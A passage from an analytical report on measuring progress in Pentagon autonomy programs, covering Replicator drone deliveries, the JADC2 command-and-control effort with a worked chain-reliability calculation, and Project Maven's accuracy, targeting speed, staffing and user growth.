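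The Pentagon's inspector general announced in July 2024 that it would examine the effort, and on September 2, 2025, five days after Replicator's deadline, it issued an independent evaluation of whether the first tranche of systems could meet Indo-Pacific Command's needs. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is wholly classified, and the office has not released a redacted version. ("Department of War" has been the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025.) Even a favorable report would describe how the command plans to fight, so the secrecy is not evidence of a bad result. CRS still called the investigation "ongoing" in January 2026, apparently unaware that it had ended, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on its one sentence about deliveries.

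### After the handover

The Journal also reported that Replicator had moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new body under Special Operations Command. The Pentagon later told The Washington Times (2025) that DIU had handed over the whole portfolio. A defense official called the move a "successful transition", while Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) said the Pentagon had dissolved a program that was "limping along".

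Adm. Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command and Replicator's main customer, thought the program had only been renamed. When asked about it at a conference in December 2025, he said, "It's alive. It's alive." Breaking Defense's *'It's alive'* (2025) reports that he described simulations and live exercises held away from the Western Pacific. Paparo's view deserves some weight because he would have to use these drones in a war, but he did not say how many had been delivered. At the same event, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that DAWG was working on larger drones for one-way attacks. Some of what DAWG later bought would not have been on Replicator's list.

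Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin launched Replicator 2 in September 2024 to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones, and the Pentagon planned to request money for it in the 2026 budget, according to *Small-drone defense is next in Pentagon's Replicator buying push* (Albon, 2024). It changed hands even sooner than the first Replicator effort. In August 2025 Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead all counter-drone work and gave it Replicator 2's resources. The task force announced its first purchase under the Replicator 2 name in January 2026, nearly 16 months after the launch. Austin's goal is harder to assess than Hicks's because the public record contains no target number of defensive systems to compare with deliveries.

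In July 2026 Hegseth reorganized the work again and put both DAWG and the task force under a new manager for unmanned systems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The closest thing to a later count came from that manager's office in November. According to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), it had spent about $782 million that year on systems for Central Command, which covers the Middle East:

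- Over 1,300 one-way attack drones.
- Over 100 uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles.
- More than 24,000 counter-drone systems.

About 94 percent of the 25,000 systems in the headline figure are counter-drone equipment, so the total does not prove that Replicator eventually delivered ten times what it promised. The announcement also does not define what counts as one system. The remaining 1,400 or so are the kind of system Replicator promised, but they went to a different command at least four months after the deadline, and the announcement does not attribute any of them to Replicator. The figures suggest that the Pentagon had become able to buy attack drones by the thousand, but they don't show how many of Replicator's own drones arrived. After two changes of management in less than a year, the Pentagon itself might now find that hard to work out.

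### What a billion dollars could buy

Without a count, it is natural to try to estimate one from the budget:

number of systems = money available ÷ average price

If the average price was $500,000, $1 billion would buy 2,000 systems, the fewest that could count as "multiple thousands". At $200,000, it would buy 5,000. Kumar gave $150,000 to $200,000 as the going American price for a longer-range attack drone, and said the Pentagon was aiming for $10,000 to $50,000 with a new one modeled on Iran's Shahed. In a later program, Drone Dominance, the Pentagon planned to pay $5,000 each for the first 30,000 small attack drones, falling to $2,300 in later rounds, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*.

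| Average price | Systems for $1 billion | Systems for $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| $200,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| $150,000 | About 6,700 | About 3,300 |
| $50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

Replicator's money did not all go to drones at a single price. In an invented but plausible $1 billion budget, the Pentagon spends $200 million on software and testing, $300 million on 300 boats, and $500 million on drones at $175,000 each. It gets about 2,860 drones, for a total of about 3,160 systems, which comfortably meets the goal. With half the money, divided the same way, it gets about 1,580 systems and misses the goal.

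So the goal was affordable on the planned budget, and Hicks's team had made a plausible promise. But the plan left little slack, and with only the money that arrived in time, the program could have fallen short even if every factory had performed perfectly.

The calculation doesn't show how many drones the Pentagon received. It also doesn't show that each drone cost $2 million ($1 billion divided by perhaps 500 drones), because much of the money was paying for drones still in production, for software and for development, and some of it had only just become available. The last two rows of the table don't show that Replicator overpaid, either, because a $5,000 drone that helps a platoon attack a nearby vehicle can't replace one that has to cross a wide stretch of ocean.

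### The case for Replicator

Hicks and Sherman argue that the number of drones was never the whole goal. They also wanted to show that the Pentagon could buy new technology quickly, and then to repeat the method with other equipment, hence the name. They had this broader goal before the count disappointed. The charter that Hicks signed on the day of the speech describes each 18-month effort as a way to find and remove "key systemic barriers", and Replicator 2 followed within 13 months.

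There is evidence that buying practice changed, at least for a while. The first deliveries came about nine months after the speech, whereas the department's major programs take about 12 years on average to deliver a capability. This comparison somewhat overstates Replicator's speed, because the Switchblade was already in production. Three-quarters of the 30-odd companies that won contracts were not traditional defense suppliers. The services, not DIU, did most of the buying, and Allen said that they had become comfortable with quick, open calls for commercial products. Hicks and Sherman estimate from their reading of the budget lines that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into the kinds of systems that Replicator had supported.

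It is much harder to show that Replicator caused the later boom. Cheap drones were proving useful every day in the war in Ukraine, and a new administration brought its own enthusiasm for them. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one Drone Dominance competition. It might well have done so without Replicator. DIU also did not set itself up to measure the change. Defense Daily's *DIU Lacks Performance Goals For Scaling Commercial Technology, GAO Says* reports that auditors found no performance goals for DIU's wider push to get commercial technology into use.

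The Pentagon has also abandoned one of Replicator's main ideas about reform. Hicks and Sherman wanted the services to run their own purchases because they believed that central offices had left little lasting change. The July 2026 reorganization moved toward central control. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* makes the new manager the "single joint integrator" for all unmanned programs. This may work better, but if it does, it will be evidence against the theory that Hicks and Sherman were testing, even if faster contracting survives.

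Their second argument is that Congress's budget process broke down. Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and never passed one for 2025. They write that the initiative was designed to need no special funding, "but it did assume a regular process". This excuses much of the shortfall, because a full-year continuing resolution for defense had no precedent and held up half of the planned money until the last eight weeks.

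The missing 2025 money probably explains part of the shortfall, but it doesn't excuse all of it. Hicks and Sherman themselves point out that the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions since 2011, so a late budget in 2024 was quite predictable, and a two-year promise should have allowed for it. The delay also can't explain why a program that was on track in January 2025 had delivered only hundreds of systems by June. Production trouble may explain more of the shortfall. AeroVironment reported that high winds and wildfires in Southern California had interrupted its manufacturing, though it was only one of several suppliers. No budget would have fixed the testing failures the Journal described.

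Hicks and Sherman suggest that the goal "may have indeed been met" in the months after the deadline. They left the Pentagon in January 2025 and write that they can't say whether industry delivered enough by the end of August 2025 or, if it didn't, why. Their suggestion is reasonable, because thousands of systems were on contract and factories were still producing them when Allen left. Unless the Pentagon canceled many of those orders, the total probably passed 2,000 at some point.

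The announced goal included a date. If the 2,000th system arrived in April 2026, for instance, Replicator was about eight months late but still remarkably quick by Pentagon standards. The government's acceptance records would show the month without having to reveal where any of the drones went.

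## Judging progress when there is nothing to count: Joint All-Domain Command and Control

An auditor with the right records could settle the argument over Replicator by counting drones, but JADC2 has no equivalent count. The Pentagon has worked on it since 2019. In February 2024, Hicks announced that a first version was ready but would not say where it was or what it was for.

Here command and control means directing whole forces, not just groups of drones. It includes collecting information, deciding what to do, and getting orders to the units that will carry them out. "All-domain" means land, sea, air, space and cyberspace together. In 2023 the Pentagon added "Combined" to the name to include allies, making it CJADC2.

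### What the network should do

In a simple example from GAO's *Battle Management* (2023), an aircraft spots a threat and automatically sends the data to a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts), whose commander orders surface ships to attack. In the full version of the idea, the data goes to whichever commander can best act on it. AI picks it out from many other reports and suggests a weapon, which might belong to a different service from the aircraft.

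Suggesting the right weapon is difficult. Thomas Browning, a Pentagon research official, told an industry audience in 2024 that a commander with a perfect picture of the battle would still have to decide "who should shoot who". He compared the failure to coordinate fire to children's soccer, where everyone chases the ball (Breaking Defense, *‘Who should shoot who?’*, 2024). If every unit that hears about a target fires at it, the force wastes missiles on one ship and leaves the others unattacked.

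Current practice is much more manual. Data reaches an operations center from several systems on several screens, and analysts retype it into another system because the sources have different formats or secrecy levels. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) calls this "swivel chair" analysis. This work is slow, and AI tools can't make good use of data that stays in separate systems.

Eliminating the retyping would be useful even outside combat. Planners at Central Command used to collect information separately from operations and logistics staff and combine it in slides. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, then connected two large data systems so that planners could see a supply problem as soon as they drew up a plan.

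### Separate projects, then a shared strategy

In July 2019 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a panel of senior officers that reviews needs across the services, set JADC2's broad goals, which were to share threat data securely and to make and carry out decisions faster than an adversary could. A coordinating team followed in January 2020, the defense secretary's strategy in May 2021, and an implementation plan and a public summary of the strategy in March 2022. By then each service had its own project under way.

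The Air Force set the first requirements for its project, the Advanced Battle Management System, in 2018. GAO found that by January 2023 the service had allocated nearly $600 million to it, reorganized its leadership three times and delivered no new capability. One part of the project would use a KC-46 refueling tanker to relay data between F-35 fighters and command centers on the ground. It built on a successful demonstration in December 2019, but technical problems delayed the first two prototypes by almost a year, to fiscal 2024. The Air Force also dropped a planned link to the F-22, which can't share data with the F-35, partly because the two jets have different communication systems.

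Another part, cloud software for North American air defense, was due in September 2023, but the Air Force had not decided what it would contain by then. Officials planned its contents three months at a time, using feedback from users. This is a sensible way to write software, but it makes a deadline almost impossible to miss, because whatever is ready on the day can count as the delivery.

The Army's Project Convergence is a series of large experiments. The Army began with its own technology in 2020, added systems from the other services in 2021, and planned to try more than 250 technologies in 2022, some of them from allies. The number of technologies tried is a poor measure of how well they worked. The Navy's Project Overmatch is mostly classified. Navy officials told GAO that they were working on the Navy's own gaps first, so even a complete success might not have connected a ship to an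 Army battery.

GAO's 2023 review also found that the Pentagon had no overall cost or schedule for JADC2 and had not identified which existing weapons would be part of it. Yet the coordinating team's documents showed that almost all the critical tasks in the implementation plan were on schedule in August 2022. Both can be true because many of the tasks were preparatory. One was to identify and implement standards for communication between machines, and officials delivered a first version on time. Such standards are necessary for systems to exchange data, but they do not guarantee it.

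The team did try to count, by drawing up an inventory of every system with at least half its planned funding devoted to command and control, including radios, sensors and satellite links. But the services interpreted JADC2 differently when they filled in the inventory, so the total would have depended partly on who was answering.

### The capability announced in 2024

CDAO revived an older series of tests, the Global Information Dominance Experiments, to speed up the work. Roughly every three months, staff from different commands try out new combinations of software and data. In August 2023 Hicks gave the office until the end of the year to deliver a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2.

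On February 21, 2024, Hicks announced that it was "real and ready now", with low latency (little delay) and extreme reliability, as C4ISRNet (2024) reported. She gave no figure for either, and cited security as the reason for not saying more. The phrase itself doesn't help much. Breaking Defense pointed out that the Pentagon's software policy doesn't define a "minimum viable capability". It does define two similar terms:

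- A **minimum viable product** is an early version that lets users try basic functions and comment on them.
- A **minimum viable capability release** is the first set of features suitable for operations.

The difference is roughly that between a prototype and something a unit could use in a war. Hicks's wording could have meant either.

CDAO's deputy head, Margaret Palmieri, had said in January that the minimum viable capability was "largely a connection of existing capabilities". DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* reports that Col. Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiments, said the first year had focused on "global integration". This meant helping the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, the 11 headquarters that run American military operations, see and respond to events around the world. Craig Martell, then head of CDAO, said the capability covered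 the first set of uses, far from all of them.

It was probably mainly a tool for awareness and planning at senior headquarters, made by linking existing software. Getting that working in about half a year without starting a new program is a respectable result, especially compared with the Air Force's $600 million, but it is still some way from an aircraft passing a target to a ship. The 2023 experiments included work on long-range attacks against ships, but the Joint Fires Network, the software for matching targets to weapons across the Pacific, did not have its first experiment with version 1.0 until June 2024. The following month Radha Plumb, the new head of CDAO, said the past year's work had covered both global integration and "fires" (attacks on targets), with technologies that were "mature or maturing".

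Officials also gave different impressions of whether anyone was using the new capability. In her speech Hicks quoted a combatant commander who told her that the advances expected from CDAO were "dead in the water" until Congress passed the 2024 budget. Breaking Defense concluded that the military apparently couldn't use the system yet. A day later Strohmeyer said that the combatant commands and the Joint Staff were using it in "current real-world operations", though not at the scale the team wanted. The two accounts could both be true if a few headquarters had working connections and the rest were waiting for money.

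All of this came from the official who ordered the work and the office that did it. They also had a reason to sound confident, because they presented the milestone partly as a signal to China (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon’s CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*).

The best evidence from a user came a year later, when Central Command told GAO that, after adopting data-sharing tools shown in one of the experiments, it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. This deserves more weight than Hicks's statement because Central Command uses the tools. But GAO did not publish the starting number, so the increase could have been from 5 targets to 50 or from 50 to 500. The figure also does not show how many of the additional targets were correct, or whether the tools were part of the capability that Hicks announced.

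### What the auditors found

For its 2025 audit, GAO interviewed officials from all 11 combatant commands and read classified and public documents. It found no framework that could guide spending on CJADC2 or track progress toward its goals, although the Pentagon had requested more than $1.4 billion for the effort in fiscal 2025. Officials at several commands couldn't explain how their own projects contributed. GAO's examples of large data-sharing projects came from eight commands. Indo-Pacific Command was among those asking for guidance on which efforts to prioritize.

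The units that had made progress weren't passing on what they had learned. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which runs its own series of experiments, told auditors that other organizations had trouble copying its method because there were no formal written guidelines. GAO warned that without such guidelines, some units would spend time solving problems that others had already solved.

Secrecy rules were a larger obstacle. Once data is marked as closed to foreigners, the marking can be hard to change, even when officials agree that sharing the data would help the United States. The services' authority to classify data doesn't let them move it between classification levels, and officials blamed this for some of the longest delays. CJADC2's leaders told GAO that such problems were beyond their purview, and the officials GAO asked didn't know of anyone working on a solution.

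Stars and Stripes summarized the audit as finding "only piecemeal progress". That is fair but leaves out GAO's praise for the experiments and for a requirements document that the coordinating team completed in October 2024. The document lists 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform, such as tracking a target continuously as it moves between domains. The list is the closest thing JADC2 has to a specification, but as GAO summarizes it, it doesn't set how quickly or how often a system must perform each function.

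The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, on a framework. It argued that its existing process for managing groups of related programs would be sufficient once it matured. In July 2026 GAO still listed all three as open, meaning it had not confirmed a fix for any of them. The Pentagon may have done more than the list shows.

The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD’s Implementation* (2025) examined a narrower question, whether CJADC2 was improving information sharing with allies. It found progress, but the Pentagon was still sharing secrets through multiple separate networks, each linking it to particular partners. The intended replacement is the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), an Air Force network for chat, email, files and calls. SABRE had no clear definition of full operational capability or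 of what its first usable release must contain at minimum.

Without these definitions, the inspector general's staff could not determine how far SABRE would support the CJADC2 goal, even after watching it at a coalition demonstration in 2024. Program staff said that SABRE would probably never have a clear definition of full capability, because it is software. They later replaced "initial" and "full operational capability" with the two "minimum viable" terms in the software policy. The new terms suit software better, but they still require a written definition of the minimum. The Air Force agreed to write one and estimated that it would finish by August 2025.

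Some of the delay in connecting allies is outside the Pentagon's control, and it would be unfair to count that part against the engineers. The United States might have agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two have no agreement with each other, they can't use the same network.

### The effort in 2026

By 2026 the Pentagon was putting much more money into shared software. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* (2026) gives these amounts for the budget line that pays for it, Mission Command Applications:

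| Fiscal year | Amount | Status as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending |
| 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request to Congress |
| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year | Planned requests |

The 2027 request is about eight times the 2026 amount, and the five years from 2027 total more than $9.6 billion. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would expand access to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir software at the center of the Pentagon's current plans for CJADC2. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made Maven a program of record. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command was already using it.

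Pentagon officials wrote that the money would move the capability on from "fragmented deployments", a fairly candid description of what existed two years after Hicks's announcement. The phrase also suggests that the announcement had some substance, since there were already deployments to connect.

The services are still building their own systems. The Army's 2027 request includes $3.7 billion that would go mostly to its Next Generation Command and Control program, according to Janes. This is more than the whole joint request, but the two aren't directly comparable because much of the Army's money is for infrastructure and data transport. The budget doesn't show whether the separate projects will work together.

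Operations also provide some evidence. In May 2026 the Army's 82nd Airborne Division provided AI and network support for Project Freedom, an American operation in the Strait of Hormuz. Gen. Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the division was synchronizing more than 100 fighters, attack aircraft and other crewed and uncrewed systems, according to DefenseScoop's *CJADC2* coverage. An Army headquarters coordinating jets in a real operation is much closer to the purpose of JADC2 than a budget request is. But Caine's statement does not show how much of the coordination went through the new network and how much through radios and liaison officers.

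### Testing one task from end to end

When a program has no units to count, outsiders can pick one task that it should make possible and follow that task from beginning to end:

1. Choose a task that officials have used to explain the program, and choose it before looking at the results.
2. List the links, meaning the steps that must all work for the task to succeed.
3. For each link, find out whether it has worked outside a demonstration, in which organizers pick the time, the scenario and the equipment.
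4. Find out how long the whole task takes and how often it succeeds.

The task should cross at least one boundary between services, because JADC2 is meant to connect them. GAO's example works well if the aircraft is an Air Force F-35 and the target is an enemy ship. Dividing the task into five links is a simplification, but it is enough to sort the public evidence.

| Link | Relevant public evidence | Setting |
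|---|---|---|
| The F-35 finds and identifies the ship | Depends mainly on the jet's own sensors | Not specific to JADC2 |
| The data gets from the F-35 to the command network | F-35s exchanged data with other aircraft in 2019 | Demonstration |
| Software combines reports and proposes a weapon, and a commander chooses | Joint Fires Network 1.0 in June 2024 | Multinational wargames |
| The order and target data reach a US Navy ship | Tests in 2023 from combatant command to shooter | Experiment on live networks |
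| The ship's crew confirms that the data is good enough to fire on | The same 2023 tests | Experiment on live networks |

The evidence for the last two links comes from Palmieri's account in Breaking Defense. It is stronger than the evidence from a typical demonstration because the tests used live data on real networks. She said a later experiment had repeated the process with more types of weapon. Her quoted remarks don't include how many attempts failed or how long the attempts took.

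So there is public evidence that each link after the F-35's own sensors has worked at least partly, but it comes from different events with different equipment. It does not show that the five links have worked together. That matters because a chain is less reliable than its links. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each link works 90 percent of the time and that failures are independent:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

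The whole task succeeds only 59 percent of the time. Other assumed figures show where improvement would help most:

| Assumed reliability of the links | The whole task succeeds |
|---|---|
| All five at 90% | 59% |
| All five at 98% | 90% |
| Four at 99%, one at 50% | 48% |
| All five at 90%, each with an independent backup at 90% | 95% |

The row with one weak link shows the main worry when services build separately. Four project offices could each accurately report 99 percent reliability while the task fails more than half the time because nobody is responsible for the fifth link. The backup row shows the best argument for JADC2, which is that a network with a second route at every step can be much more reliable than any of its parts.

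Real failures often aren't independent. If each of the five links failed 10 percent of the time, the task would succeed 90 percent of the time if they always failed together, but only 50 percent of the time if no two ever failed together. Jamming could disable several links and their backups at once, so the success rate in an exercise without jamming may be much higher than the rate in a war.

One successful demonstration is weak evidence for the same reason. A chain that works 59 percent of the time will probably succeed in a single demonstration, but it has only about a 1 in 200 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. Ten straight successes would therefore be much more informative.

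Speed works differently, because the times of the links add up. Suppose finding the ship takes 1 minute, sending the data takes 1, proposing a weapon takes 2, the commander's decision takes 10, and passing on and checking the order takes 2. The total is 16 minutes, in which a ship at 30 knots travels 8 nautical miles. AI that proposed the weapon instantly would save 2 minutes. If an analyst also spent 20 minutes retyping the report, automating that step would save ten times as much.

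Not everything called CJADC2 should be tested against a missile attack. If the capability delivered in 2024 was mainly for global awareness, a planning task would be fairer, such as finding out whether ships that one command wants to borrow are needed elsewhere. In any case, evaluators should use several tasks and keep some unannounced, because managers will tune a network to the task they expect.

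### Whether a concept can be late

The Pentagon responds to complaints about missing milestones by calling JADC2 a concept, which implies that no completion date applies. The coordinating team's briefings from 2020 to 2024 described it as neither a program with a set cost and schedule nor a concept with a single end state. CDAO's *CJADC2* similarly calls it "not a single system" and says the Pentagon is developing and fielding it iteratively.

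This is largely right about completion, because armed forces will never finish improving how they direct their units. A fixed end state would also have become outdated. Officials first promoted JADC2 as connecting "every sensor to every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that this idea is now largely seen as unrealistic and unhelpful. Managers held to that goal would have spent years connecting systems that did not need each other's data.

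But a city can still measure how long its fire engines take to arrive, and GAO asked the Pentagon for measures of that kind, not for a completion date. Officials have also cited dates when they were favorable. Hicks said that the teams had delivered the minimum viable capability "on time and on target", which implies that they had a deadline they could have missed. The coordinating team's own campaign plans for 2027 and 2030 contain time-bound goals.

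Individual tasks can have deadlines even if the concept has none. The Pentagon could promise, for example, that by the end of 2027 a Navy crew will receive usable target data within 15 minutes of an Air Force jet finding a ship, in at least 27 of 30 attempts under jamming. (The numbers are invented.)

Secrecy is a better reason for not publishing such results, since a rival would benefit from knowing how often the network fails and why. But it can't explain the missing framework, because GAO's auditors had read classified documents too. Officials could also still show Congress the success rates in private before lawmakers decide on the $2 billion.

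## Judging whether software works and is used: Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video automatically. Some of its first users thought so little of the software that they disconnected it. The project later grew into the much more ambitious Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon has put at the center of its plans for JADC2. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using that system, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Maven had gone from delivering less than officials promised to delivering a good deal more. But officials have published far more about how many people use the software, and how fast they work, than about how often it is right.

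### A detector for drone video

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, started the project on April 26, 2017, with a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Its first job was to sort through video from surveillance drones, which were recording more than analysts could watch (Breaking Defense, 2017). Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who directed the work, said analysts spent 80 percent of their time on the "mundane, administrative tasks" that came with staring at video. When they saw something, they typically typed it into a spreadsheet, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

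Work had approved the project after a $120,000 demonstration. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who conceived Maven and ran it until 2021, paid a startup to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This story comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. Much of the public history of Maven's early years depends on this one book because the project has long been exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Kraus suggests that Manson's sources may sometimes have given her a curated view.

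The team's public goal was to have algorithms working in a war zone by the end of 2017. According to the Department of Defense, Cukor said they would begin with 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. Officials don't seem to have announced how accurate the algorithms had to be.

The team met its target date in December 2017, when the software began helping special operations analysts identify objects in video from ScanEagles, which are small scout drones. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). One reason was that the terrain differed from the training footage. IBTimes UK quoted Shanahan as citing more scrub brush, fewer buildings and unfamiliar animals. The plan was to add more small drones over the next few months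 and the larger Predators and Reapers by the summer of 2018.

The users were less impressed than the developers. Maven had delivered the software on time, but Kraus recounts that special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, so at that point it could hardly be called fielded. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, and during one live raid it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong.

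By May 2018 the project had delivered half a dozen capabilities, with deployments to commands in Africa and the Middle East, according to Defense Daily. It reached more than 60 sites that year, although many potential users remained reluctant. Google, one of its main technology partners, decided not to renew its contract after employees protested against working on military AI. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

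Replicator had two years to meet its goal. Someone judging Maven after two years, in April 2019, could fairly have called it a disappointment. The Pentagon's plans for it were also modest. A Department of Defense budget document for fiscal 2020 still described a program to "augment and automate" the analysis of drone video, and projected a drop in funding from $221 million that year to about $45 million a year afterward. That budget line may not have covered all of Maven's funding, but it doesn't look like the budget for a system that every combatant command would be using by 2026.

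### From detector to targeting platform

At first, most users saw Maven's detections in the video software they already had. In 2018 Cukor began working with several organizations, including the data company Palantir, on a dedicated platform. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how a strike can pass through it:

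1. Computer-vision models search drone and satellite feeds and draw yellow boxes around possible targets.
2. The boxes appear on a map together with data from other sources. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
3. A user selects a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same screen.

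Maven originally promised only object detection, which is now one input among many. This helps explain how a weak detector could become part of a popular product. Cukor recalled in 2026 that before these tools, people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. Those figures are surely rough, but they suggest that most of the time to be saved was in work other than analysis, as with the retyping that JADC2 is meant to end.

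The turning point for Maven was Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By that May, after some early technical trouble, the XVIII Airborne Corps was frequently using Maven to find "points of interest" and pass them to Ukrainian forces. Kraus reports 70 on some days and a record of 267. Unlike most figures about military AI, these come from a real war, but they only count the points the Americans sent and don't measure how many the Ukrainians hit.

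### How often it is right

Very few accuracy figures are public, and they are old. The first comes from the early Somalia deployment, where most detections were wrong. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy reportedly fell below 30 percent in snow.

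The two figures, less than half right and 60 percent right, may measure different things, so they may not show progress. Suppose some footage contains 100 vehicles, and the software draws 150 boxes, 60 of them around vehicles and 90 around rocks and sheds. It has found 60 percent of the vehicles (its *recall*), but only 40 percent of its boxes are correct (its *precision*). The same detector could therefore be described as 60 percent accurate or as less than half right, depending on which measure is used.

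The comparison with human analysts is also less damning than it looks, because a great deal depends on how a unit divides the work. If the 60 and 84 percent figures are both for recall, then out of 100 vehicles:

| How the unit works | Vehicles found |
|---|---|
| Nobody watches the footage | 0 |
| Analysts check only what the software has flagged | 60 at most |
| Analysts watch everything without the software | 84 |
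| Analysts watch everything, and the software flags what they miss | About 94 |

The last row is correct only if people and software miss vehicles independently of each other (1 − 0.16 × 0.40 ≈ 0.94). Both would probably miss the well-hidden ones, so the real gain from using both would be smaller.

The first row matters because, as CSIS points out, nobody reviewed the footage from some drones that recorded around the clock in Iraq and Afghanistan. For that footage, 60 percent is a large improvement. But a unit that had been watching everything carefully would find fewer vehicles if it started checking only the yellow boxes.

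The detector has probably improved since 2024. CSIS writes that the whole system's performance has "improved dramatically", though it gives no newer accuracy figure. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites studies suggesting that the vision models traditionally put on drones have generally stopped improving on leading benchmarks. Maven's models don't have to fit on a small drone, so the finding may not apply to them. A new test on recent footage, with separate results for snow, desert and forest, would show whether the detector has improved.

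### How fast it works

The best-known speed figures come from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models. The official said the military could previously process fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that adding Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, raised it to 5,000. Steckler reports these numbers, and CSIS reports the same tenfold and fivefold gains, citing an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book. Steckler and CSIS are very likely repeating one person's estimate.

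In March 2026 the agency's director, Frank Whitworth, gave a much higher figure, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

| Figure | What it counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 267 a day, 2022 | Points passed to Ukraine | Manson's book |
| Under 100 a day | Targets processed before computer vision | NGA official |
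| 1,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision | NGA official |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed with computer vision and Claude | NGA official |
| 1,000 an hour, March 2026 | Targeting recommendations | NGA director |

At Whitworth's rate of 1,000 an hour, the software would produce 24,000 recommendations in a day, nearly five times the official's highest figure. Both figures could be right if people reject or never get to most of the recommendations, or if his rate applies only to the busiest hour. The figures measure how much the software can show people, and none includes an error rate.

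The figure of 5,000 may also go out of date. In 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court over the label. If another company's model replaces Claude, the speed and error rate could change, and someone would have to measure them again.

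### How many people it needs

The most striking claim about Maven is that it lets a much smaller staff do the same targeting work. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the XVIII Airborne Corps during its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2023 and 2024. It found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many experts consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American military history.

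This is better evidence than an official's estimate because outside researchers studied a particular unit and task. But they worked on a joint project with the corps, which had developed this way of using Maven and had an interest in its success. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. A real enemy would jam links and move its vehicles at inconvenient times, and the cell might have to work for weeks instead of days.

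It is also unclear who counts as staff. The 20 people in the cell depend on others who label training images, maintain the data connections and write the software. If 200 people did that work for the whole military, they would hardly affect the comparison, because they would serve many cells at once. If each cell needed 200 of its own, the saving would be about ninefold instead of a hundredfold, which would still be remarkable.

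### How many people use it

Maven's growth is better documented than its accuracy. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, to expand access to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* reported that there were then hundreds of licenses. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to nearly $1.3 billion. The Marine Corps said in August 2026 that about 5,500 Marines had used Maven in the previous month (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

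| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Hundreds | Licenses | Defense Daily |
| May 2025 | Over 20,000 | Users | CSIS |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | People using it | Harper |
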